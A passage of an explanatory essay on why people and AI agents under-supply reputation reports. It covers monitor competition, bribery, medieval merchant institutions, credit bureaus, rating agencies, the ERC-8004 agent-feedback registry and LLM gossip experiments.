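But that may not cover a monitor's costs. At α = 100, a monitor that serves half of the population earns at most 0.005, which by the paper's cost formula is enough to observe only a third of interactions. Under stern judging, monitors end up observing nearly all of them, so they must be running at a loss. The model allows this because monitors compare themselves only with each other, and neither can go out of business. In a real market, one of them probably would, and the survivor could then raise its fee.

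### Why clients must be loyal to their strategy but not to their monitor

Monitoring becomes established most easily when clients react quickly to differences between monitors but are slow to change how they play the donation game. At the start, monitors invent nearly all their verdicts, so discriminators often help defectors by mistake and earn less than the defectors. If discriminators soon gave up, the monitors would have no clients left to compete for, so slow changes in play give the monitors time to improve.

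Stronger competition mainly speeds up this improvement. It does not directly change how much monitors eventually observe, because a higher α makes clients more sensitive to quality but lowers the fee in the same proportion. Each client a monitor wins is therefore worth less.

Nakamura and Dieckmann compare their result to the Red King effect in biology, in which the slower-evolving of two species that depend on each other does better because the other has to adapt to it.

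Real clients may find it hard to react as quickly as the model requires. A person who buys two cameras a year can't tell from her own experience which of two rating services is more accurate. She would have to rely on someone who had compared many clients' results, and gathering those results takes effort too.

### Why image scoring fails

Under image scoring, monitoring collapses even if everyone starts as a discriminator. Suppose everyone begins with a good reputation and the monitors make mistakes in 10% of their judgements. After one round, 90% of people have a good reputation. Discriminators refuse to help the other 10% and get a bad reputation for doing so. The share with a good reputation falls to 82%, then to 76%, and approaches 50%.

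Better observation doesn't solve this problem. A client with accurate information can refuse to help a cheat, but refusing makes her look as bad as he does, so the information doesn't bring her any more help. Clients therefore have little reason to prefer an accurate monitor, so observation stops and defectors take over.

Image scoring can sustain cooperation if an institution forgives occasional refusals. *Adherence to public institutions that foster cooperation* (Radzvilavicius, Kessinger and Plotkin, 2021) models a public institution whose members each watch a different, randomly chosen action by the same person. A tolerant institution calls her good if at least one member does. Even a tolerant institution with just two members lets image scoring support high levels of cooperation. A discriminator who has refused one cheat usually keeps her good reputation, because the other member has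 probably seen her help someone.

### Simple standing or stern judging?

Simple standing and stern judging can both sustain Nakamura and Dieckmann's monitors. The two rules differ mainly in what happens when the two monitors disagree about someone.

Suppose everyone is a discriminator and two monitors each serve half of them. Both monitors observe everything but get 10% of their judgements wrong. If the monitors agree about a recipient, they disagree about the donor only when exactly one of them makes a mistake, which happens 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of the time.

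If they disagree about the recipient, the rule matters. Under stern judging, one monitor should approve of the donor and the other should not, whether he helps or refuses. They therefore disagree about him too, unless exactly one makes a mistake, so the chance of disagreement is 82%. The share of people they disagree about, *D*, settles where

*D* = 0.18(1 − *D*) + 0.82*D*, or *D* = 50%.

Under simple standing, both monitors approve of a donor who helps, so only a refusal passes on their disagreement. Half of the donors refuse in this situation, which makes the chance of disagreement (18% + 82%)/2 = 50%. Then

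*D* = 0.18(1 − *D*) + 0.5*D*, or *D* ≈ 26%.

According to the model's equations, people help each other 85% of the time under simple standing and 70% under stern judging. With a single monitor, both figures would be 90%. Even if mistakes were extremely rare, two monitors using stern judging would eventually disagree on the reputations of half the population, and cooperation could not exceed 75%. Competition between monitors keeps fees down, but under stern judging it also removes much of the agreement that makes reputations useful.

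Nakamura and Dieckmann's simulations show the same difference. Under simple standing, monitors observe less as observation becomes more expensive, and cooperation stays high. Under stern judging, they keep observing almost everything, because clients need accurate information to avoid helping people the other monitor disapproves of.

However, stern judging is easier to establish than simple standing. It needs less competition between monitors, and higher observation costs raise the minimum benefit of help required under simple standing but not under stern judging.

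Stern judging also wins if one monitor uses it and the other uses simple standing. The stern monitor's clients refuse to help some of the other monitor's clients, who are more willing to help them. The stern monitor's clients therefore earn more, and their monitor attracts more votes. Competition can thus replace simple standing with stern judging, even though simple standing produces more cooperation. If there are enough defectors, a monitor that uses image scoring can then beat the stern one, and cooperation may collapse.

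All these results are for two monitors. Nakamura and Dieckmann leave open whether one of many competing monitors would become dominant. They also suspect that if clients moved instead of just voting, one monitor might take the whole market, even if both offered the same service at the same price. A single monitor would avoid the disagreements, but its clients would have no rival to compare it with.

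### Monitors who lie or take bribes

The monitors in Nakamura and Dieckmann's model invent verdicts to save money, but they never favour anyone. A real monitor might take a bribe from a dishonest seller to call him good.

If nothing rewards accuracy, dishonest reports can ruin a reputation system even when nobody takes bribes. In *Deception Undermines the Stability of Cooperation in Games of Indirect Reciprocity*, Számadó, Szalai and Scheuring (2016) simulated 100 players who learned about each other through free gossip. At least 80% started out honest, and the rest called everyone good, called everyone bad, or reported the opposite of what they believed. In the main set of simulations, cooperation lasted 10,000 generations in 96 of 1,700 runs under simple standing, 2 under image scoring and none under stern judging.

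Lying neither helped nor hurt these players, so the share of liars drifted at random until reputations were too unreliable to support cooperation. Monitors with paying clients have a reason to be accurate, because inaccurate information can lose them votes. But a few people may pay a monitor more for a false verdict than its clients pay for true ones.

Kessinger and Plotkin calculate how large a bribe would have to be. Suppose 1,000 people each pay the 0.39 tax from the earlier example to one official, who earns about 392 per round and loses his job if he is caught taking a bribe. With a 1% chance of being caught, he will want at least 1% of his salary, or 3.92, for each false verdict. A defector who paid this every round would keep a good reputation and receive help worth 5, leaving her with 1.08. An honest taxpayer earns 3.53, so bribery doesn't spread.

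With a 0.1% chance of discovery, the bribe falls to 0.39 and the defector keeps 4.61, so others will copy her. To prevent bribery in this example, the chance of discovery must be above about 0.38% per round. If the tax were half as high, the chance would have to be above 0.65%, because an official with a smaller salary has less to lose. Splitting the job among several officials makes no difference in the model, since each would accept a smaller bribe but the defector would have to bribe them all.

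A higher tax does not always help. Some people might evade the tax and offer a bribe only after an audit catches them. If audits rarely catch them, they seldom need to bribe anyone, so a higher tax costs honest taxpayers more than it costs evaders.

Somebody must also discover the bribes, and the model includes neither the cost of doing so nor the risk that the investigators are corrupt. Számadó and colleagues raise the same problem with gossip, where someone who checks whether others are telling the truth may lie about what she finds. *The social leverage effect* (2024) argues that institutions promote cooperation only if enough people resist this kind of second-order free-riding for reasons of their own. It cites evidence from 23 societies that institutions work better where people are more honest even without incentives. This is only a correlation, and good institutions may also make people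 more honest.

People may keep following a bad institution if everyone else does. Radzvilavicius and colleagues find that someone who trusts her own judgement will sometimes refuse to help a person the institution calls good, and others will then refuse to help her. The risk of losing help gives people a private reason to look up the institution's verdicts, which is useful when the verdicts are sound. But it also means someone who knows a verdict is false may be better off acting on it anyway.

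Small communities may have good reason not to fund a central institution generously. Kessinger and Plotkin show that such an institution adds less when members of each group already agree about each other through gossip. Its main benefit is then to help people cooperate with outsiders. Rational people will therefore pay a lower tax for it, which makes its officials cheaper to bribe. Kessinger and Plotkin do not model how people would found such an institution, which they regard as a question for political science.

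## Which institutions have kept reputation information flowing?

In the twelfth and thirteenth centuries, merchants from Italy, Flanders and elsewhere met at the Champagne fairs, in what is now north-eastern France. They often traded on promises of later payment or delivery, and a merchant who broke his promise might be hundreds of miles away before anyone found out. Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990), in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, took the fairs as inspiration for a model of a judge, the "law merchant", who cannot force anyone to pay but still gets traders to look each other up and report cheats.

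### How the law merchant makes checking worthwhile

In the model, no two traders ever meet twice. Suppose an honest deal earns each trader 10 coins, while cheating an honest partner earns 30. If traders know nothing about each other's past, they all cheat. The judge changes this by adding several steps to each deal:

1. **Query.** Before trading, each trader can pay the judge 2 coins to ask whether the other has an unpaid judgment against him. Both traders learn who has asked.
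2. **Trade.** Each trader is honest or cheats. Nobody deals honestly if either of them has an unpaid judgment or did not make a query.
3. **Appeal.** A victim can spend 5 coins on bringing a complaint, but only if she made a query before the deal.
4. **Judgment.** If the complaint is valid, the judge awards her 20 coins.
5. **Payment.** The cheat pays or refuses, and the judge records any refusal.

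Working backward from the last step shows why each step is worthwhile. Suppose the cheat has to sell goods in a hurry to raise the 20 coins, so that paying costs him 25, and that a coin from the next deal is worth 0.8 coins today. Each future honest deal earns him 10 − 2 = 8 coins, so all his future deals are worth 8 × 0.8/0.2 = 32 coins today. He pays because refusing would save him 25 coins but lose him those 32. The victim can therefore expect to recover 20 coins by spending 5 on an appeal. Cheating earns 30 − 25 = 5 coins, which is less than the 10 from honesty. A trader who skips the query saves 2 coins but loses a deal worth 10, because her partner knows that she can't appeal.

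In Duffy and colleagues' trust game, checking a partner was worthwhile only if some partners were cheats. Under the law merchant, a trader who pays for a query also gains the right to complain, so traders keep paying even if nobody has cheated for years, and their fees can support the judge when there are no disputes.

More generally, let an honest deal be worth 1 and cheating be worth α. Let *Q* be the cost of a query, *C* the cost of an appeal, *f*(*J*) what it costs a cheat to pay damages of *J*, and δ the weight of the next deal compared with today's. The system works if

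(1 − *Q*)δ/(1 − δ) ≥ *f*(*J*) ≥ max[α − 1, *f*(*C*)].

Damages must be high enough to make cheating unprofitable and to cover the cost of the victim's appeal, but low enough that the cheat would rather pay than give up trading. In the example, any award from 16 to 25.6 coins would meet both conditions. An award of 30 would cost the cheat 37.5 coins, so he would refuse to pay. Victims would then stop appealing, and the judge would never hear about the cheating.

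The system can work despite high costs if traders are patient. With δ at 0.9, it works even if cheating pays seven times as much as honesty, a query costs a third of an honest trader's profit, an appeal costs as much as three honest deals earn, and half of any payment is lost on the way to the victim. Nobody cheats in equilibrium, so nobody pays for an appeal, and the only regular expense is the query.

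### A judge who extorts honest traders

The judge could threaten to report an unpaid judgment against an honest trader unless the trader pays a bribe. Milgrom and colleagues show that traders can resist if they all expect that anyone who pays once will face the same demand again.

In the example, a trader who has ever paid a bribe expects the judge to demand 28 coins before every later deal, which is all he could make by cheating after paying for a query. He therefore has no future profits to protect. The most he can gain by paying a first bribe is 28 coins, minus the bribe, by cheating today's partner. If he refuses, he misses today's deal but keeps future deals worth 32 coins. He should refuse even a tiny bribe, and the judge, who loses a query fee, has no reason to ask. This works as long as

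α ≤ 1 + (1 − *Q*)(2δ − 1)/(1 − δ),

which in the example means that cheating must earn no more than 34 coins.

Milgrom and colleagues think it would be harder to stop a cheat from bribing the judge to hide an unpaid judgment than to stop the judge from taking payments from honest traders. An honest trader loses by paying, but a cheat and a judge can both profit from hiding the judgment. In Kessinger and Plotkin's model, corrupt officials also take bribes to hide cheating.

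### What happened at the real fairs

In *What lessons for economic development can we draw from the Champagne fairs?*, Edwards and Ogilvie (2011) argue that the fairs did not depend on private judges. The counts of Champagne appointed fair-wardens to hear merchants' disputes, and by the 1260s the wardens could confiscate goods, impose fines and imprison people. Merchants could also use other princely courts, town courts and church courts. Edwards and Ogilvie accept that informal reputation probably mattered too, but they find no evidence of a universal code of merchant law.

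Milgrom and colleagues acknowledge that merchants did not have to make a query before each deal. They argue that because the fairs controlled entry, a merchant could presume that anyone he met there was in good standing. That would serve the same purpose as a query, but only if the fairs guarded their entrances.

The wardens did use exclusion against debtors who had left Champagne. They wrote to the authorities wherever the debtor had gone, and after at least three letters they could threaten to ban all merchants under those authorities from the fairs. In 1299–1300 they threatened London's merchants with a ban because the mayor would not enforce a Florentine's debt of 1,600 livres. But Edwards and Ogilvie find only two mentions of such bans before 1260, neither over an ordinary commercial debt, and by then the fairs had been flourishing for about 80 years.

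The law merchant model describes a system that could work, but the fairs are poor evidence that it did. They are better evidence that someone who profits from trade may pay to protect it. The counts earned large revenues from the fairs. When a nobleman robbed some moneychangers on their way to one in 1148, the count complained that such crimes would ruin "my fairs". The town courts also had reason to serve merchants well, because court fees were the towns' only regular income and merchants could take their disputes elsewhere.

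### The Maghribi traders

Close-knit groups may spread reputation information without a judge. The best-known example is the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants who worked across the Muslim Mediterranean in the eleventh century. More than 800 of their letters, accounts and other papers survive from a synagogue in Old Cairo. The merchants sent goods to agents overseas, who could easily steal them or lie about the sale price. In papers from 1989 and 1993, the economist Avner Greif argued that agents stayed honest largely because an agent who cheated one merchant would lose work with the others too.

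In Greif's model, merchants have a selfish reason to avoid a known cheat. Harbord (2006), in *Enforcing Cooperation Among Medieval Merchants*, sets out the equations. Suppose an agent could steal 100 coins, has no other source of income, and values a coin next period at 0.9 of a coin now. Each period there is a 10% chance that he loses his job through no fault of his own. If he has a good name, he then has a 50% chance per period of finding another. A wage of about 10.8 coins would keep him honest. A known cheat would need 19, because nobody else will hire him if he loses this job, so he has less to lose by stealing. Merchants therefore prefer agents with a good name, even if they bear the cheat no grudge.

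This explains why merchants would use reputation information, but not why a victim would supply it. Greif's model assumes that everyone can see what every agent has done. Harbord points out that if only the employer can see what his agent has done, and changing agents costs him anything, he will keep an agent who has cheated him, and agents will then cheat freely. He finds a solution in Greif's own account of the Maghribis, who shunned a cheat only until he had compensated his victim. The prospect of compensation gives victims a reason to speak up, as damages do under the law merchant, but it also tempts people to make false accusations. Harbord suggests that another Maghribi custom, which allowed traders to cheat a merchant who had been accused of cheating, may have discouraged this.

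Historians disagree about how much the Maghribis relied on reputation. Edwards and Ogilvie, in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital*, argue that none of Greif's examples shows that a coalition existed, and that the traders used courts to enforce agreements with agents. They accept that some traders belonged to a web of trusted associates that helped enforce contracts informally.

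In *The Maghribi traders*, Greif (2012) went through the disputed letters one by one. In one case, Abūn ben Sadaqa, a trader in Jerusalem, was accused of embezzlement and complained that nobody there would be his partner. Edwards and Ogilvie thought the accusation was made in a court of law. Greif replies that the original word, *majlis*, means any place where people gather.

In another case, a merchant in Egypt complained to a court several times about his agent in Tunisia, then threatened to tell Jewish communities "in east and west" what the agent had done. Greif takes this as a sign that the court could not make the agent pay and that bad publicity was more effective. But the merchant used both, making his threat in an appeal to the court.

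Greif's earlier reply, *Contract Enforcement and Institutions among the Maghribi Traders* (2008), calculates that less than 1% of the documents' content concerns any legal activity. The figure is useful but limited, because courts can deter cheating even when people rarely write about them, and the synagogue's papers are not a systematic record.

The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests. Greif says he never denied that the Maghribis used courts. According to his summary of the debate, Edwards and Ogilvie first called the legal system the main way of enforcing contracts, but later concluded that the evidence was too thin to show how much it mattered. Goldberg's *Trade and Institutions in the Medieval Mediterranean* describes traders who used both gossip and legal mechanisms. The letters are good evidence that bad reports travelled far and hurt people's business, but weaker evidence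 that the whole group would boycott a cheat. They can't show that reputation would have been enough without courts.

### Why permanent ostracism can silence victims

Shunning cheats forever is the harshest penalty a community can impose without violence, but it can give victims a reason to stay silent. Ali and Miller (2016), in *Ostracism and Forgiveness*, show that this can happen even if reporting takes no time or money and nobody retaliates.

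In the simplest example, Ann, Bob and Carol each trade with the other two. Each pair meets privately at random times and chooses how large a deal to make. If both partners are honest in a deal of size *a*, each earns *a*. Someone who cheats an honest partner earns *a* + *a*², so the temptation to cheat grows faster than the size of the deal. Suppose the prospect of future deals with one partner is worth ten times the size of each deal.

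If Bob and Carol had only each other to consider, they could trust each other with deals up to size 10. At that size, honesty would be worth 10 now and 100 later, and cheating would be worth the same total, 10 + 10² = 110, all of it now. The threat of losing both partners should make larger deals possible, so suppose all three agree on deals of size 12.

Suppose Ann cheats Bob. If Bob tells Carol, they both shun Ann forever. Carol also learns that Bob no longer has a relationship with Ann to lose, so she will trust him only with deals of size 10, which makes his relationship with her worth 110 to him. If he says nothing, Carol will still agree to a deal of size 12, and he can cheat her and earn 12 + 12² = 156. He therefore keeps quiet and cheats Carol. The same problem arises with any deal larger than 10, so under permanent ostracism the three do no better than if each pair ignored what happened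 in the others.

Forgiveness can fix this. If the community will eventually readmit Ann, Bob can still expect future deals with her. Cheating Carol would put those deals at risk, so he is more willing to report Ann and stay honest himself. Ali and Miller prove that temporary ostracism can do strictly better than permanent ostracism if the group is large enough or its members are patient enough. With the numbers above, four people are enough. In their proof, the community forgives each cheat at a different random time. If it forgave everyone at once, a cheat could return on the same day as the people he hoped to trade with, and the scheme would no longer help.

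The law merchant and, by Harbord's account, the Maghribi traders readmitted cheats who paid compensation. This fits Ali and Miller's result, although compensation also gave victims a simpler reason to report cheating.

Records of who met whom can also help. Ali and Miller's problem arises only because Carol doesn't know that Bob and Ann have met. If the meeting were public and Bob could prove what happened, Carol would take his silence as a sign that something had gone wrong. Auction sites have such records, which villages that depend on gossip usually lack.

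### Credit bureaus

A bank knows which of its own customers repay their loans, but not whether a new customer repaid their last bank. Credit bureaus solve this by pooling lenders' records. *Information Sharing in Credit Markets* (Marco Pagano and Tullio Jappelli, 1993) models when lenders will agree to share these records.

Suppose two towns have one bank each, a fifth of newcomers are bad risks, and each bad loan loses $500. If 100 people move to each town from the other every year, seeing the other bank's files could save each bank 100 × 0.2 × $500 = $10,000 a year. If only ten people move each way, the saving is $1,000. An exchange that costs each bank $3,000 a year would be worthwhile in the first case but not in the second. Pagano and Jappelli find that lenders have more reason to share when borrowers move often and differ widely in quality, and when sharing is cheap. Lenders have less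 reason to share if they fear that new competitors will use the information to take their best customers. The investors in Hoffmann and colleagues' experiment also shared less when they were competing.

Even when sharing benefits every bank, each would prefer to read the others' files and keep its own closed. Credit bureaus therefore commonly let lenders see only the kinds of data they contribute themselves. A bank that withholds its borrowers' records has to lend to new applicants without seeing their records at other banks. The rule works well because banks constantly need information about new applicants, and because contributing takes little extra effort when they already keep payment records for their own use.

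José Liberti, Jason Sturgess and Andrew Sutherland (2022) studied how a pool of shared credit information grows in *How Voluntary Information Sharing Systems Form*, using records from a US commercial credit bureau. Lenders weighed the chance to enter new markets against the risk of more competition for their existing borrowers. Those that stayed out at first lost borrowers to those that had joined, which eventually pushed them to join too. Competition can therefore discourage sharing until enough rivals take part, and then encourage it.

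Sharing also seems to improve lending. *Information Sharing, Lending and Defaults* (Jappelli and Pagano, 2002) compared countries and found more bank lending and lower credit risk where lenders shared information. Countries with good bureaus may also have better banks and courts, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of sharing. *Sharing Information in the Credit Market* (Doblas-Madrid and Minetti, 2013) offers stronger evidence from lenders that joined an American bureau at different times. Late payments and defaults fell after lenders joined, especially among firms that lenders otherwise knew little about.

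### Rating agencies and readers who did not pay

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely companies and governments are to repay their bonds. John Moody published his first bond ratings in 1909 in a book he sold to investors, and the industry continued to charge readers for decades. But in 1970 Moody's began charging companies to rate their bonds, and Standard & Poor's followed in 1974.

One explanation is that the agencies could no longer stop people from reading ratings without paying. Photocopiers had made it easy for one subscriber to pass ratings on to many others. Non-subscribers can also infer a bad rating from a bond's price, which falls when subscribers sell.

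The economist Lawrence White, in *The Credit Rating Agencies* (2010), discusses this explanation alongside several others and considers the question unsettled. The railway company Penn Central went bankrupt in 1970, which frightened investors and may have made sound companies more willing to pay for proof of their quality. Regulators had also long used ratings to restrict which bonds banks could hold, so issuers needed ratings to sell bonds to banks. And a rating is useful to both issuers and investors, so an agency can charge either.

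Offices had been buying modern photocopiers for about a decade before Moody's changed its policy, so free-riding alone doesn't explain the timing very well. Free-riding may have made the old model less profitable, while the bankruptcy and the regulations made issuers willing to pay for ratings.

Agencies that charge issuers don't need to exclude anyone, so they can publish their ratings for all to use. But their income then comes from the companies they judge, which can switch to a more generous rival. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, by John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie (2012), compared Moody's and Standard & Poor's ratings of the same 797 corporate bonds from 1971 to 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than Standard & Poor's. Once Standard & Poor's charged issuers too, its ratings rose and the gap disappeared. The increase was concentrated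 in bonds that were expected to bring larger fees or had lower credit quality, where an agency had more reason to be generous.

A rating agency that rates too generously risks losing the investor trust that makes its ratings worth buying. That risk deters agencies less when regulations require investors to use ratings whether or not they trust them.

### Giving each reporter something to lose

The arrangements that work either make it hard to use information without also supplying it or reward people directly for supplying it. For example, a bank can read other banks' files only if it shares its own, and a merchant can collect damages only by complaining to the judge. Rating agencies lost the ability to keep non-subscribers from using their ratings, and they replaced subscription income with fees from the issuers they rate, which gave them a reason to inflate the ratings.

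The credit bureau's rule would give the camera buyer little reason to report, since she may never need information about another seller. The law merchant's rule suits her better because it rewards her for this complaint instead of threatening to exclude her later. An auction site can apply it by offering refunds to buyers who explain what went wrong and provide evidence. She then has a reason to report the seller even if she never returns, and the site can use her report to warn or remove him. This may be one reason eBay received many more complaints than negative ratings. But buyers claim refunds only for problems serious enough to be worth the effort, so the site would still receive few reports from mildly disappointed buyers.

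## Does the problem remain when the participants are AI agents?

A mildly disappointed buyer rarely thinks a report is worth her time, but a software agent that shops for her could file one anyway. Remembering purchases, reporting on them and looking up sellers take the agent almost no effort, because it can log what it ordered and what arrived, send a report within a second, and read hundreds of old reports before each purchase.

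Other obstacles remain. An agent can easily record that a translation arrived on time, but checking whether it is good may take as much work as translating the text again. Readers still have to find out whether a reporter ever used the service. And a company whose agent warns other companies' agents about a bad supplier is helping its rivals. The investors in Vienna shared less when they were competing, and a company could tell its agent not to share such warnings.

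### A public registry of feedback on AI agents

ERC-8004 is a standard for identifying and rating AI agents. It went live in January 2026 on Ethereum and a few days later on BNB Smart Chain and Base. All three are blockchains, public ledgers that anyone can read and, for a small fee, write to. The standard has three parts:

- **The identity registry** gives each agent a number and a link to a file that describes its services.
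- **The reputation registry** stores feedback. A reviewer attaches a number and up to two labels to an agent, and can link to evidence such as proof of payment. An agent's registered owner and operators cannot rate it, but anyone else can.
- **The validation registry** is meant to hold independent checks of agents' work. Nobody had launched it on these three blockchains by mid-May 2026.

The reputation registry has no official score. Readers choose which reviewers to count, and the software returns the average of their ratings.

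Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every entry in the first two registries up to 13 May 2026.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
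| Records per reviewer | 4.9 | 387.4 | 40.0 |
| Records without evidence of an interaction | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as linked to others | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Records from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback once those records are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

More than half of the agents on Base had at least one rating. But at least 70% of those rated agents had no valid file listing a service, so it is unclear what experience many of the ratings could describe.

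Only 0.6% of the records on Base included proof of payment, or about 740 records for 51,000 registered agents. Reviewers might have paid without attaching proof, so Xiong and colleagues also searched for the payments. Only 6.2% of Base reviewers had ever sent the kind of transfer needed to pay an agent in digital dollars through x402, a payment system for software. A reviewer who never paid can still usefully report whether an agent's server responds, but probably knows little about the quality of its paid work.

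The same people also seem to control many of the reviewer accounts. Xiong and colleagues traced the account that first sent money to each reviewer and flagged reviewers funded from a common source. Shared funding doesn't prove a common owner, since one company may fund accounts for many unrelated customers. But reviewers in the largest groups also worked through long lists of agents, giving similar scores with the same labels, which looks more like automation than independent opinion.

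Forging a reputation costs very little. The median fee for a feedback record was 5.5 cents on Ethereum, 0.42 cents on BNB Smart Chain and 0.27 cents on Base. An agent with four ratings that average 80 needs four ratings of 100 to raise its average to 90, which costs about one cent on Base. The median agent needed only one such rating. A forger can also ruin a rival's average, because the registry accepts almost any number. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would reduce that average to zero.

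Even honest records are hard to combine, because reviewers use the same field for scores out of 5, scores out of 100, yes-or-no answers and revenue in dollars.

These registries therefore have plenty of records but too few informative ones. The low fee helps both honest buyers and forgers, but an honest buyer still gains nothing from a report, while a forger keeps the whole benefit of a false one. Lowering the fee can thus increase false reports more than true ones. The market was also very young. The median agent on Base had received only about $0.70 in payments that Xiong and colleagues could trace to it, so there may have been little genuine experience to report.

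Xiong and colleagues suggest requiring reviewers to put down a deposit, which they would lose if someone successfully disputed their report. This would deter forgers, but the York experiment suggests that even a tiny charge would also deter many honest reporters. Their other proposal, requiring proof of payment, is easier on honest buyers because they already have it. But a seller could use a second account to buy from his own agent, losing only the transaction fee. To make this harder, the registry could count all reviewers with the same source of funds as one reviewer.

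ERC-8004 leaves it to outside services to judge reviewers. These services would be monitors in the sense used above, but Xiong and colleagues found that they did not yet exist. Somebody would have to pay for them, and those who didn't pay might also benefit.

### Fast judges that disagree

A language model can judge an action in seconds, so judging should take much less effort, but different models may reach different verdicts. In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) gave 21 models a set of 43,200 short scenarios in which one person helps another or refuses, and asked whether the first person deserved a good reputation.

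Nearly all the models approved of helping good recipients and disapproved of refusing them, but they disagreed about bad recipients. Most approved of helping a bad recipient and differed on refusals, which puts them between image scoring and simple standing. Only Llama 3.3 70B came close to stern judging. The verdicts of nearly all the models also changed with the gender and cultural background that people's names suggested.

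Pires and colleagues then simulated populations of 100 whose members judged as the models did, and in which help gave the recipient five times what the helper gave up. When everyone shared the same reputations, cooperation was about 96% under rules close to stern judging, 75% under those close to simple standing and 51% under those close to image scoring. When members judged separately, Llama 3.3 70B's rule, which had produced the most cooperation of those compared, produced the least, with almost none. Claude 3.5 Haiku's rule, which is close to image scoring, still produced a moderate amount.

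Every model tested moved towards image scoring when told that its goal was to maximise cooperation. This shift helps if each agent keeps its own records, but could do harm if all agents share a single set. Newer models may judge differently, but speed alone will not make their judgements agree.

### Agents that gossip for free

Researchers have also run experiments in which artificial agents share information about each other, but none of the four below sets a stated price for a report. They test whether agents can use reputation information to cooperate, not whether agents would free-ride on others' reports.

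In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) had language models play the donation game. They told each agent to care only about its own long-run payoff, and no two agents met twice. In the gossip version, the recipient had to write a public message about the donor, choosing one of five tones from praise to harsh criticism. The rules stated that messages did not directly change anyone's payoff. The table shows how often donors helped when the agents believed the game would continue indefinitely, averaged over five runs.

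| Model | Without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 36% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat mode | 0% | 94% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning mode | 0% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% |

Gossip clearly helped, although results varied widely between runs for the models with the lowest rates. It also still worked when some agents lied. When two agents always defected, praised each other and falsely criticised everyone else, the other agents still earned more on average than those two for most models.

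Zhu and colleagues also prove that gossip can sustain cooperation among patient agents, but the proof works only if reporting doesn't lower an agent's payoff. In the proof, donors consider only whether anyone has reported the recipient for defecting. An agent's reports about others therefore never affect its own payoff, so it loses nothing by telling the truth. If reporting did lower an agent's payoff and agents could stay silent, each would do better by staying silent, for the same reason as in Suzuki and Kimura's model.

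Agents could solve this by refusing to help those who stay silent, as sellers do in Gazzale's model. Zhu and colleagues added one silent agent, and the others helped it less and less. But the silent agent also defected every time, so the result doesn't show whether the others would have punished silence alone.

The reasoning models followed their incentives more closely than the chat models did. When Zhu and colleagues told agents that the game would end after a fixed number of rounds, which removes the selfish reason to cooperate, the reasoning models mostly stopped helping, while some chat models kept helping. If the same difference applied to reporting, the reasoning models would be the first to stop when reporting lowered their own payoff.

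*Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes RepuNet, a system that gave agents more choice about gossip. After each encounter, an agent updates a written opinion of its partner and a score from −1 to 1, then decides whether to gossip and whether to stay connected to that partner. In tests with a prisoner's dilemma, a resource-sharing game and an investment game, cooperation collapsed without RepuNet and lasted with it. However, Zhu and colleagues point out that this work included altruistic agents from the start, which may explain some of the willingness to gossip.

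RepuNet's agents preferred to share good news, whereas people in the reporting experiments mostly paid to report bad behaviour. Similarly, the chat models in Zhu and colleagues' experiment mainly wrote neutral comments about defectors, though the reasoning models usually criticised them. Agents that avoid criticism could fill a record with praise but omit the warnings later users most need.

The other two experiments used trial-and-error learners instead of language models. Lin and colleagues placed one learning agent among others that followed fixed rules such as simple standing and stern judging. The learning agent learned whom to help and what signals to send about others, and reached 99% of the full-cooperation benchmark. Agents trained with standard learning methods ended up treating everyone alike.

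Sending signals cost the agent nothing, but the signals changed how others behaved and so affected its own later rewards. In a small population, the rewards from this influence might offset a small reporting cost, which can't happen in Suzuki and Kimura's infinite population. The same influence could also reward an agent for sending false signals.

In *Gossip Agents*, Wu and Silva (2026) had 15 agents play a prisoner's dilemma in randomly drawn groups of five. Agents shared their opinions automatically and truthfully, and gave up nothing by doing so. They cooperated in about 95% of rounds, whereas agents without reputations learned to defect. In a second game, ten agents picked apples that grew back only if some were left on the trees. Agents with reputations collected more than 110 apples each, compared with about 50 for those without.

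But Wu and Silva also rewarded agents directly for having a good reputation. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting earned an agent 1 extra point per round, while its reputation could add or subtract up to 1 point. An agent that always defected against cooperators could therefore gain 1 point from defecting but lose 2 through its reputation. The experiment shows that agents respond to such a reward, but in a real market the reward would have to come from other agents, who would need reputation information to decide whom to treat well.

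### Agents that can change their names

Even a complete supply of reports may not deter an agent that can abandon its identity. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent whose reputation brings it business. In each period, the agent can serve its customers honestly for a fee, or steal part of what they entrusted to it and start again under a new identity.

Suppose an agent handles $1,000 of customers' money per period, earns a 6% fee and could steal 70% of the money. For simplicity, its volume of business stays the same until it steals. If it values a dollar earned next period at 90 cents now, staying honest forever is worth 60/0.1 = $600. Stealing is worth $700, even if the agent never works again, so it gains $100 by stealing. With ten times as much business, it would gain $1,000. Good reviews bring in more customers, so in this example they increase the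 agent's incentive to steal.

A more patient agent, which values the next period at 0.95 of this one, would get $1,200 from honesty. Whether it stays honest then depends on the cost of a new identity. Suppose a new identity costs $1 and attracts $20 of business per period. The agent can steal $14, pay $1 for another identity and repeat this forever, which is worth 13/0.05 = $260. An established agent will therefore steal unless it handles more than about $490 per period. If a new identity costs $15, repeated theft no longer pays, and any agent that handles more than about $16 per period will stay honest.

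In these examples, every thief immediately loses all its customers, as if everyone had heard about the theft, so extra reports would change nothing. Making identities more expensive would make a difference. ERC-8004 identities are also transferable, so a dishonest operator could buy an agent with a good record.

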